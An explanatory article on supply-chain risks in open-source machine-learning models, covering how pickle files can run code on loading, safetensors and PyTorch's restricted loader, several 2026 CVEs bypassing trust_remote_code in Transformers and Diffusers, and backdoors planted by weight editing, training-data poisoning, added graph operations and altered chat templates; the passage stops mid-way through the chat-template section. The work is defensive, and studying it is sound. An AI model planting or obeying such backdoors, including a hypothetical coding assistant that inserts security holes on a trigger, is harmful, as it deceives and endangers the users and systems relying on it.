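# Supply-chain risks in open-source machine-learning models, and MITRE's work on them

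## What is in a downloaded model, and why is it hard to trust?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs examples through the function and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The result is a very large file of numbers and a few small files that other programs need in order to use the model. Training a strong model takes expensive hardware and a lot of data, so most developers never do it. They download a model that someone else trained and build on it, much as programmers build on code libraries that strangers wrote.

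Supply-chain risk for models is the chance that a downloaded model harms the system that uses it. The harm may come from the model's original maker, someone who altered it later, or an impostor using a trusted name. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, including those made through the supply chain. MITRE has also worked with the security company Robust Intelligence and Indiana University on a tool for looking up the risks of public models.

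### The hub and its owner

Most public models are on Hugging Face, a model hub where anyone can open an account, publish a model and download other people's. The producer trains or alters a model and uploads the files as a model repository. The hub stores them under a name that combines the account and model names, and shows the documentation and a download count on a web page. The user often never sees that page, because one line of code containing the name can fetch and load the files. Hugging Face scans uploads, but nobody approves a model before it goes public.

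Hugging Face (2026) published its latest report on the hub on 30 November. According to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the platform then held more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small web applications, many of which run a model). Users had added about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year.

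A small share of the models on Hugging Face gets nearly all the downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports, from Hugging Face's summer figures, that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The number of bad models on the hub is therefore a poor guide to danger, because one bad model near the top of the download list could reach more people than thousands at the bottom.

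On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and said it reached 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. The sale has not closed, but it probably will. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies were still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays that US Justice Department officials want to know whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. Their concern is competition, but this concentration also matters for security because one company's account rules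 and scanners stand between most producers and most users.

### One base model, many hands

A base model is one that somebody, usually a large laboratory, trained from scratch. Other people then rework it in a few standard ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples and so changes the weights.
- An adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds a small extra set. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all, a small adapter may hold two thin matrices with about 65,000 numbers between them. The loading program adds their product to the original layer.
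- Merging combines several models arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging their weights.
- Quantization, the usual form of compression, stores each number with fewer bits. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion parameters, which fill some 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 14 at 4 bits.

Each operation can produce a new model repository, often under a different account, and the new model can be the parent of others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees across 1.86 million models. In one example, Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from one of those two. A fault in either could spread through a good part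 of the family even if IBM had made no mistake.

Some of the busiest accounts on the hub train no base models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who quantize and repackage other people's work. Three such accounts (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together drew over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Another repackager, the community account Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derived models, behind Qwen and Google, according to Hugging Face's summer report as quoted by Constellation Research.

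Someone who downloads a compressed copy has to trust both the laboratory and whoever compressed the model. Comparing the copy's checksum with the original's does not help, because quantization rewrites the whole weight file. To check the copy, the user would have to repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings and compare the results. Few people will do this, because it requires handling the large file they were trying to avoid.

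The record of which models were derived from which is also fragile. It rests on tags in each repository's metadata, such as one that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent model's name. The uploader normally supplies the tag, and the family tree is wrong if they leave it out or name the wrong parent.

### What the files do when a model loads

A typical repository for a language model holds the parts below. The file names are the ones Transformers expects. Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library for loading models and, by Laufer and colleagues' count, the most common library on the hub.

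| Part | Usual file | What it holds | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | config.json | The type of network, with the number and size of its layers | The loading library, before it builds the network |
| Weights | model.safetensors, or pytorch_model.bin in older repositories | The trained numbers | The safetensors library, or PyTorch for .bin files |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json | Rules for turning text into numbered fragments and back | The tokenizer library, on every input and output |
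| Chat template | chat_template.jinja, or a field in tokenizer_config.json | A small program that assembles the text the model reads | Jinja, a template engine, before each reply |
| Custom code | Files ending in .py | Network designs that the library lacks | The Python interpreter, if the user allows it |
| Model card | README.md | Description, licence, intended uses, parent model | People and the hub's website |

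The configuration is a page of settings, but it can also point to a Python file in the same repository. If the user has switched on an option called trust_remote_code, the library will fetch that file and run it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on malicious configurations that cause code to run during loading even though the model itself has not been changed.

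How much a weights file can do depends on its format. Files ending in .bin normally use pickle, Python's general storage format, which can make the loading program call functions. Safetensors files store only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

The chat template is easy to overlook because it comes with the model and runs out of sight. A language model receives a conversation as one long string of text, in which markers separate the standing instructions from the user's words and from earlier replies. The template builds that string and can contain conditions and fixed text of its own. *Trust at Inference Time*, from the security and data company Splunk, describes the template as a layer that executes at every run, "whether the user knows it's there or not".

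People who run models on their own computers often download a single GGUF file instead of separate files. It packs the weights, metadata and template together for programs such as llama.cpp. Splunk counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The format is convenient, but a user who wants only someone's compressed weights also gets that person's template.

The remaining part, the model card, is the only one written for people. The loading library does not need it, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's files. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of 238 words. With each generation of derived models, cards grew shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text, so a reader is likely to learn less from the page of a model further from its origin.

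### Like a software package, except that nobody can read it

Software developers have faced many of these risks before. Sites such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, let anyone publish a package of code and anyone else install it with one command. An attacker can steal a maintainer's account, register a name that looks like a popular one, or corrupt a package that many others depend on. Model hubs are exposed to the same attacks. Jack Cable and Aeva Black worked on open-source security at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*, they argue that hubs should work towards the security principles that CISA had already helped write for package repositories.

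A downloaded model is harder to inspect than a software package. A competent reviewer can read a package's source code and compare two versions to see which lines changed. Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one may show billions of numbers that have each changed slightly. Researchers can work out what some parts of a network respond to, but they have no method for turning a weight file into a list of what the model will do.

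Models also differ from software packages in how they depend on one another. A package usually lists the packages it needs, and the installer fetches them, so an upstream fix can reach everyone who uses it. A fine-tuned or quantized model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights. If the parent's producer publishes a corrected version, the descendants are still based on the old one until somebody rebuilds them. Adapters are an exception, because they load the parent separately each time. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research that found dependencies between language models are often implicit and poorly tracked, so it may be unclear who needs to rebuild.

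Since the weights are unreadable, a sceptical user might instead check how the producer made them, but only if the producer has published enough information. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source model must also come with sufficiently detailed information about its training data. People use the terms interchangeably, but the difference is large in practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the training-data information the definition requires. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Their figure is higher than Mozilla's partly because it covers all kinds of models, including many small, older ones that classify text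 and images, while Mozilla looked at prominent releases.

Cable and Black write that without the data, users have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate vulnerabilities in a model. Having the data does not necessarily solve the problem. Full disclosure lets outsiders look for planted examples in the training data, but a large model's data is far too big for anyone to read through, and most users could not afford to retrain the model as a check.

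### Malicious, unsafe and vulnerable

A malicious model is one that someone altered or published to harm its users. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated the name of a genuine OpenAI release, Privacy Filter, and copied its model card almost word for word. A script in the repository, loader.py, downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines.

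An unsafe model is one whose format or code could run or hide harmful instructions, whether or not it does. Nguyen and colleagues follow one example, a small sentiment classifier that a scanner flagged because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The model had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories on GitHub. It was also used in 82 Spaces and fine-tuned into 24 other models, some of which inherited the risky format. The flag does not mean that the file has hurt anyone. But if the file were hostile, or if someone who gained control of the account swapped in a hostile one, an attack could spread to many of the people and projects that use the model.

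A model can also be merely vulnerable, meaning it has a weakness that nobody planted but that an outsider could exploit. Examples are an image classifier that a carefully altered picture can fool and a model repository that depends on a software package with a known security hole. Authors do not agree on these words. Nguyen and colleagues call every model in their flagged set "vulnerable", including those whose only fault is an unsafe format.

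Models without safeguards raise a separate problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safety training had been removed. Such a model may help its user attack other people, but it matches its label. Cable and Black distinguish this problem from supply-chain security, which deals with harm that the person running the model does not want.

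### Two ways to do harm

A downloaded model can cause harm in two main ways. One is by running harmful code on the user's machine. The code may come in a pickle file, as custom Python or in a script that the user starts by hand, and it generally has the same permissions as the program that launched it. On a developer's laptop, it may be able to access passwords, source code and the keys to company servers. The damage can be done before the model produces any output, so the model does not have to work.

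A model can also behave badly without running any hostile code. Its weights may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A coding assistant with a backdoor could write sound programs for months, then insert a security hole when a request contains a certain phrase. The damage depends on what the model is connected to. A chatbot can mislead its reader, whereas a model with access to email or a company's database can act on bad instructions directly.

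Hostile code and backdoored weights call for different defences. Hostile code consists of instructions, so a scanner can search for it, and a file format that cannot hold instructions removes one place to hide it. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among billions of others, and a safetensors file can hold it as easily as any other file can. The chat template falls between the two. It is a program that can change what the model reads, but the template engine normally confines it to assembling text. It can reach the rest of the machine only if that confinement fails.

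## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

When a model loads, hostile code can run from the weights file or from Python files that come with it. Pickle matters most among weight formats because almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use it, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). The trust_remote_code setting is supposed to control the Python files, but researchers found several ways around it in 2026.

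### A pickle file is a program

A running program holds a model in memory as many Python objects, such as dictionaries, lists and arrays, that refer to one another. Pickle saves these objects by writing down the steps for rebuilding them. A comment in Python's source code calls a pickle "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is a small interpreter inside Python that carries out the file's instructions, called opcodes, in order, with no loops or conditions. It works on a stack, a pile of items that it adds to and takes from at the top.

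Python's documentation lists the instructions in a harmless file containing the pair (1, 2). The first instruction gives the format version. The next two put the numbers 1 and 2 on the stack, and another replaces them with the pair. The machine then saves a reference to the pair, in case a later instruction uses it, and stops, returning whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object.

The machine can make numbers and pairs by itself. For anything more complicated, it needs functions and classes from Python's libraries, so some instructions import a function by name and others call it. The file below prints a word when somebody loads it.

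| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Finds Python's print function by name | print |
| Add text | Puts the word "hello" on top | print, "hello" |
| Wrap | Turns the word into a set of arguments for a function | print, ("hello") |
| Call | Takes both items off, calls print with the arguments and puts the result on the stack | None |
| Stop | Returns the top item to the program | empty |

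The word appears on the screen when the call instruction runs, before the loading program has received anything. The program then gets None, Python's value for "nothing", because print has no result to return.

An attacker would replace print in the pickle with a function from Python's standard library that passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. The same file can also contain all the instructions for a real model, so the user gets a working model and has no reason to suspect anything.

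### Why a program cannot load first and check later

The file contains steps for building an object rather than a finished object, and the machine carries out those steps when it loads the file. Inspecting the object before using it is therefore too late, because any hostile function has already run by the time the object exists.

Python cannot drop the call instruction, because legitimate models need it. A programmer can give a class a `__reduce__` method, which pickle calls when saving an object. The method returns the function that will rebuild the object and the arguments to pass to it. Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that rebuilds its arrays by calling a function that reads weights from a file. The pickle contains the names of the function and the file. On loading, the same instruction that printed "hello" in the example above calls this function to restore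 the weights.

Python's official *pickle* documentation explains that pickle also stores functions by name, without their code, and that the user's computer imports them from its own installed libraries. An attacker therefore needs to supply only a function's name and an argument, and someone looking through the file for suspicious code may find only a few words of text. The documentation warns near the top, "Only unpickle data you trust."

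Python's built-in pickletools module can list a pickle's instructions without running them, and model scanners, covered in a later section, do something similar. The list shows which functions the file would call, but the reader still has to decide whether those calls are normal for that model. Listing the instructions also does not load the model, so the reader still cannot use it.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive that stores the model's numbers in separate entries and uses a short pickle, data.pkl, to record how they fit together. Nearly all of a ten-gigabyte file may be plain arrays, but the few kilobytes of pickle are enough for an attack.

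### Other formats that can carry code

Kellas and colleagues name TorchScript and HDF5, alongside pickle, as formats that can include executable content. TorchScript is PyTorch's format for running a model without Python. It stores the model's calculations as code in a restricted dialect of Python, which PyTorch runs with its own interpreter. A TorchScript file is a program by design, though the dialect can do much less than full Python.

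HDF5 is a general format for scientific data and is mostly used for arrays. The risk is that Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, can also store code in it. A Keras model may have a Lambda layer, whose operation can be any Python function. Keras saves the compiled function in the model file, whereas a pickle only needs to name code that the user already has. Recent versions of Keras refuse to load a layer like this unless the user turns off a setting called safe_mode.

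Two other formats, TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX (used to move models between libraries), seem less worrying in practice. Both allow operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that had used either format.

### Safetensors leaves the instructions out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer way to store weights. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text data format, and lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers in those arrays.

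Suppose a file holds one array of two rows and three columns, with 16 bits (two bytes) per number. The header gives the type as F16, the shape as [2, 3] and the position as bytes 0 to 12. Before returning the array, the loader multiplies 2 by 3 by 2 and checks that the result, 12, matches the length of that byte range. If the file holds several arrays, the loader also checks that they follow one another without overlaps or gaps and that the last one ends where the file ends. It rejects any header over 100 megabytes.

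The limit on the header stops an attacker from tying up a computer with an enormous list, and the rule against gaps leaves no room to hide a second file. The main protection is that a safetensors header has no way to make the loader import or call a function. Kellas and colleagues note that the format is considered secure after independent security audits.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. The library still needs code that defines the network's design, and that code may come from the repository. None of the Transformers and Diffusers flaws described below depended on the format of the weights, so safetensors would not have stopped them.

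Converting a model from pickle to safetensors can also run an attacker's code, because the conversion program has to load the pickle to read the weights, and an ordinary loader will run any code in the file. It is safer to convert a suspect file with a restricted loader on an isolated machine.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch has a restricted loader, enabled by the option `weights_only`, for files that are still in pickle. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6.

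The restricted loader still follows pickle instructions, but it accepts only a short list of functions and classes and cannot import anything else. According to PyTorch's documentation, the file may contain arrays, simple types such as numbers and text, dictionaries, and anything the user has added to the list. Loading the file that prints "hello" would fail at the first instruction, because print is not on the list.

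In the resulting error message, PyTorch's developers suggest either adding the missing function or class to the list, or switching weights_only off and loading the file with full pickle. They warn that switching it off can lead to arbitrary code execution, and that users should take either option only if they trust the source. But they also write that switching it off "will likely succeed", and someone who just wants the model to work may not read much further.

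PyTorch's developers recommend turning the protection off for some files. They advise producers to save only a model's numbers and their names, but some older files contain the whole model object, which the restricted loader will not rebuild. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki, the developer who announced the new default, told users to set weights_only to False for these files.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restriction would block popular models. They could trace the function calls in 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had weights only in pickle. In 219 of those, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on PyTorch's list. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the missing functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays, so if the loader rejects a model, that is weak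 evidence that the model is malicious.

The restricted loader has also had serious bugs. One is listed as CVE-2025-32434 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws that MITRE hosts. The CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025) records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could run commands on the user's machine even with weights_only switched on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The researcher who reported it pointed out in GitHub's advisory, *PyTorch*, that the official documentation had described loading with weights_only as safe.

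Another flaw became public in January 2026 as CVE-2026-24747. According to GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader did not check that an instruction for filling in a dictionary was acting on a dictionary, or that an array contained as many numbers as the file declared. An attacker could use either mistake to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, so having an earlier version where weights_only is the default is not enough. PyTorch's developers still list memory corruption as a possibility, and the restricted loader does not protect against files that crash or stall the program.

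### Why the old formats persist

Kellas and colleagues also tracked file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model, and over a fifth had no other format. Pickle-only repositories were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors were downloaded 1.7 billion times.

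The 400 million figure is the better guide to exposure. When a repository has both formats, Transformers normally picks the safetensors file, so many of the 1.7 billion downloads probably never led to a pickle file being opened. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and pickle's share may have fallen since.

People still use pickle partly because it is convenient. PyTorch's ordinary save command uses it, and it can store almost any Python object in one line of code. Safetensors can store only arrays and short text notes, so a library that keeps its vocabulary or settings as Python objects would have to redesign its files before switching. Producers who convert their weights often keep the old file available for people with older software.

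The text-analysis library Flair shows how this can undo PyTorch's protection. Its model ner-english-fast, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in English text, has been downloaded over a million times. The model's file calls functions that are not on PyTorch's list. When Kellas and colleagues examined it, Flair's loading function turned weights_only off to load the model. A user could therefore lose the protection without changing the setting or seeing a warning from PyTorch.

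Hugging Face's scanner marked some of this model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues reviewed the file's operations by hand, then read Flair's source code to check whether those operations were normal. The file was harmless, but few users would do that much work for one model. The researchers' tool, PickleBall, automatically works out a list of permitted functions for each library.

An organisation can override libraries that, like Flair, ask for full pickle loading. If an administrator sets the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, PyTorch always uses restricted loading. Some legitimate models will then stop loading, and somebody will have to decide which functions to allow.

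### Python files beside the weights

Even a model with safe weights may need Python code from its producer, because Transformers has built-in code only for common network designs. The auto_map entry in the model's configuration specifies which file the library should open and which class to take from it.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has a similar arrangement. It combines several components, listed in a file called model_index.json, into a pipeline. An entry can name a class built into Diffusers, or a Python file in the repository and a class in that file.

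By default, both libraries are supposed to stop when they find custom code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the error message from Diffusers, which contains the file's name, a link where the user can read it, and instructions to set trust_remote_code to True to continue.

The setting allows the code to do far more than define a network. It also applies to whatever the repository contains when the user loads the model, which may not be what the user read. The producer, or anyone who takes over the account, can change the code later. The user can avoid this by pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of the repository by its identifier.

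Four flaws that became public in 2026 made loading a model unsafe even with trust_remote_code off. Many organisations forbid their staff to turn the setting on and regard loading as safe while it is off.

| Flaw | Library | What the user did, with trust_remote_code off | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | Loaded a model in the usual way | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Loaded a model from disk, or took custom code from a second repository | 0.38.0 |
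| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | Loaded a model in the usual way | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | Downloaded a model while an attacker was changing the repository | 0.38.0 |

### The Transformers flaw reported in June

Pluto Security discovered the first of these and gives the details in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. The news site SiliconANGLE reported it on 4 June 2026 in *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*. An attacker only had to add one field to a model's config.json. When someone loaded the model, Transformers downloaded Python code from another repository the attacker had chosen and ran it without a warning.

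The flaw arose because Transformers copied every field in the configuration file into its own settings, including private fields that only the library was meant to set. One private field specified the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. Since March 2025, the library had been able to fetch such code from Hugging Face in packages called kernels, which make the calculation faster. If the field's value looked like a repository name, Transformers fetched the package and ran it without checking trust_remote_code.

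The developers had anticipated part of the problem. When Transformers read a configuration, it overwrote the public version of the attention field with the user's choice, but it did not overwrite the private version, which controlled the download.

*Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the CVE Program's official record, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to the last of the 5.2 releases, and only on machines that also have an optional package called kernels. The remedy is the same either way, but the difference changes the estimate of how many people were at risk. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected Transformers versions over 27 weeks, while the kernels package had only 1.7 million downloads in roughly the same period.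 The smaller number is much closer to the real exposure, though it still includes repeated installs by automated systems. CISA's entry in the record, dated 26 May, lists no exploitation.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw quickly but did little to tell people. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a line about kernels but gave no CVE number or severity. The CVE record followed on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Around that time, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs.

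The new version ignores two private fields when it reads a configuration. It also requires trust_remote_code for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's kernels-community account. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers think of every dangerous field.

Another Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-5241, supports that argument. It concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images and loads another model as one of its parts. The CVE Program's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* describes how version 5.2.0 took the inner model's trust_remote_code value from the downloaded configuration. An attacker could write "true" there and override a user's choice of False. The flaw did not involve either of the fields that version 5.3.0 now ignores.

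### The Diffusers flaws reported in July

Zaban and Shani work for the security company Zafran, which published their findings on 27 July. Hugging Face had already released the fix, version 0.38.0, on 1 May (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). All three flaws arose because Diffusers checked for custom code in its download function but loaded the code later, in a different function. Code that this check missed could therefore run without permission.

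The clearest case is loading a model from disk, as a careful user might do after downloading a repository and looking through it. Because there was nothing left to download, Diffusers never called the function that contained the `trust_remote_code` check, and it ran any custom component named in the configuration. GitHub's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, covers this and two related cases in which the user took a model from one place and custom pipeline code from a second repository. If the model was on disk, Diffusers again skipped the check. If it was on Hugging Face, Diffusers looked for the custom file in the model's repository, did not find it, and then ran it from the second repository. These two cases are harder to exploit because an attacker would have had to persuade the user to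 name the second repository.

An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-44827, a flaw in Diffusers, without any such persuasion. A user can name a custom pipeline file when loading a model, but most people leave the name out. The download function treated a missing name as meaning there was no custom code, but the loading function turned the missing name into the text "None", added ".py" and looked for None.py. If an attacker had put that file in the repository, Diffusers ran it. PyPA (2026), which maintains Python's packaging tools and a database of flaws in Python packages, records that the rest of the repository could look entirely standard.

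GitHub withdrew its advisory for this flaw on 7 May, and the advisory has the same title as the one for CVE-2026-44513. The flaw is still real, and it has its own CVE number because a different programming mistake caused it, although the same change fixed both flaws.

The last flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. Diffusers requested the configuration, checked it, and then requested the whole repository, including the configuration again. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers could load a malicious version after checking a clean one. The gap lasted about half a second according to PyPA's *Diffusers* (2026), or 0.3 seconds according to Zaban and Shani. An attacker could not reliably target a particular user in that time, but some downloads of a popular model would fall into the gap by chance. Users who had pinned a revision were safe because both requests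 returned the same version. NVD's *CVE-2026-45804 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms which version fixed the flaw.

Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects people who have turned on trust_remote_code. The library sometimes reads the configuration from one version of a repository and then fetches the Python code from a newer one. A reputable producer, or someone using that producer's account, could briefly swap in hostile code. Transformers warns that the file is new but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. The warning recommends pinning a revision, which also keeps the code as the user reviewed it.

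## How can a model do harm without running code of its own?

A model with safetensors weights and no custom code, loaded with an up-to-date library, is safe from nearly all the attacks in the previous section. It can still give harmful answers if someone has changed its weights, its architecture (the series of operations that uses the weights) or its chat template.

### Editing a fact into the weights

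Editing a model directly is the quickest way to plant a false fact in it. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, did this in 2023 to GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI.

They used a method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. Numbers representing a subject go in, and numbers representing facts about it come out. ROME calculates a change to one layer that makes it return a different fact for a chosen subject, while affecting other subjects as little as possible. The change is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it is like the adapter described earlier, but as small as such an adapter can be. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the column and row together hold only 8,192 numbers.

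The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it didn't say that anyone had tampered with the model.

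On ToxiGen, a test of how models handle toxic language, the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but there is no reason to expect a test about toxic language to catch an error about the moon landing. The result shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere. PoisonGPT also had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the right question would have seen the wrong answer.

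*Position*, a 2025 conference paper on the dangers of model-editing tools, describes them as easy to use, inexpensive and difficult to detect.

### Poisoning the training data

Training can plant a backdoor as well as a false fact. Someone who fine-tunes a model can add examples that pair a trigger phrase with bad behaviour, and the model will learn to produce that behaviour when the phrase appears. An outsider can do the same by publishing poisoned text where a producer is likely to collect it, so an honest producer could release a model with a backdoor without knowing it.

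Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which made the attack look impractical against large models because they learn from so much text. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

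Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed.

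Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough for both.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

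Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, though, and easy to notice. The researchers do not know whether a subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code when triggered, would take more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The largest model they trained from scratch had about half as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, which people can run on a good home computer.

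The result matters most for honest producers who collect training text from the web, because an attacker who publishes their own model controls all its training data and has no reason to limit the amount of poisoned data.

### Adding operations to the architecture

Weights do nothing until a program multiplies, adds and compares numbers in the right order. Software represents that order as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each connection carries numbers from one operation to the next. Without changing the weights, an attacker can add operations that detect a trigger.

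In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built a backdoor into the architecture of image classifiers. They added a connection from the original image to a layer near the end of the network, with operations that detected a small black-and-white checkerboard. The connection added roughly zero to the layer's numbers unless the checkerboard was present, so the classifier otherwise worked as usual. When the pattern appeared, the connection added numbers large enough to overwhelm the real calculation. On a test with ten kinds of image, the checkerboard reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

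HiddenLayer developed a more precise version, called ShadowLogic, that lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. Its researchers altered a common image classifier so that it labeled any picture containing pure red pixels as a tench, a kind of fish. They also altered Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, by adding operations that replaced its output with a fixed sentence when the incoming tokens matched a trigger word. Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers also had to store a marker in the model's short-term memory to keep the backdoor active until the sentence was finished. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* targeted Phi-4 with a backdoor that intercepted web addresses as the model wrote instructions for its tools.

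These attacks need a file that stores the graph, such as an ONNX file or one in the formats of TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO. A safetensors file has no graph, and a GGUF file only names its architecture, so the program that runs the model supplies the operations. Someone who runs a standard language model from either format is therefore exposed only if that program is compromised. A model with custom Python code could contain extra operations, but anyone who can get a user to run that code has more direct ways to do harm.

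Architectural backdoors are easy to miss. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part of a graph. The survey found no confirmed attack outside the laboratory. A commercial scanner had flagged a public ONNX file called SoccerTwos for such a backdoor, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger it.

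### Hiding instructions in the chat template

Suppose a user types "Who wrote 1984?" into a chat program. The template writes a marker to open the system message, followed by standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then marks the start of the user's turn, copies in the question and adds a final marker where the answer should begin. The chat window normally shows only the question and the answer.

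An attacker can add a condition to the template, so that a certain phrase in the user's message brings extra instructions into the prompt, which is the text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the altered template in a way that amounts to this:

- If the user's latest message contains the trigger: prompt = hidden instruction + original prompt
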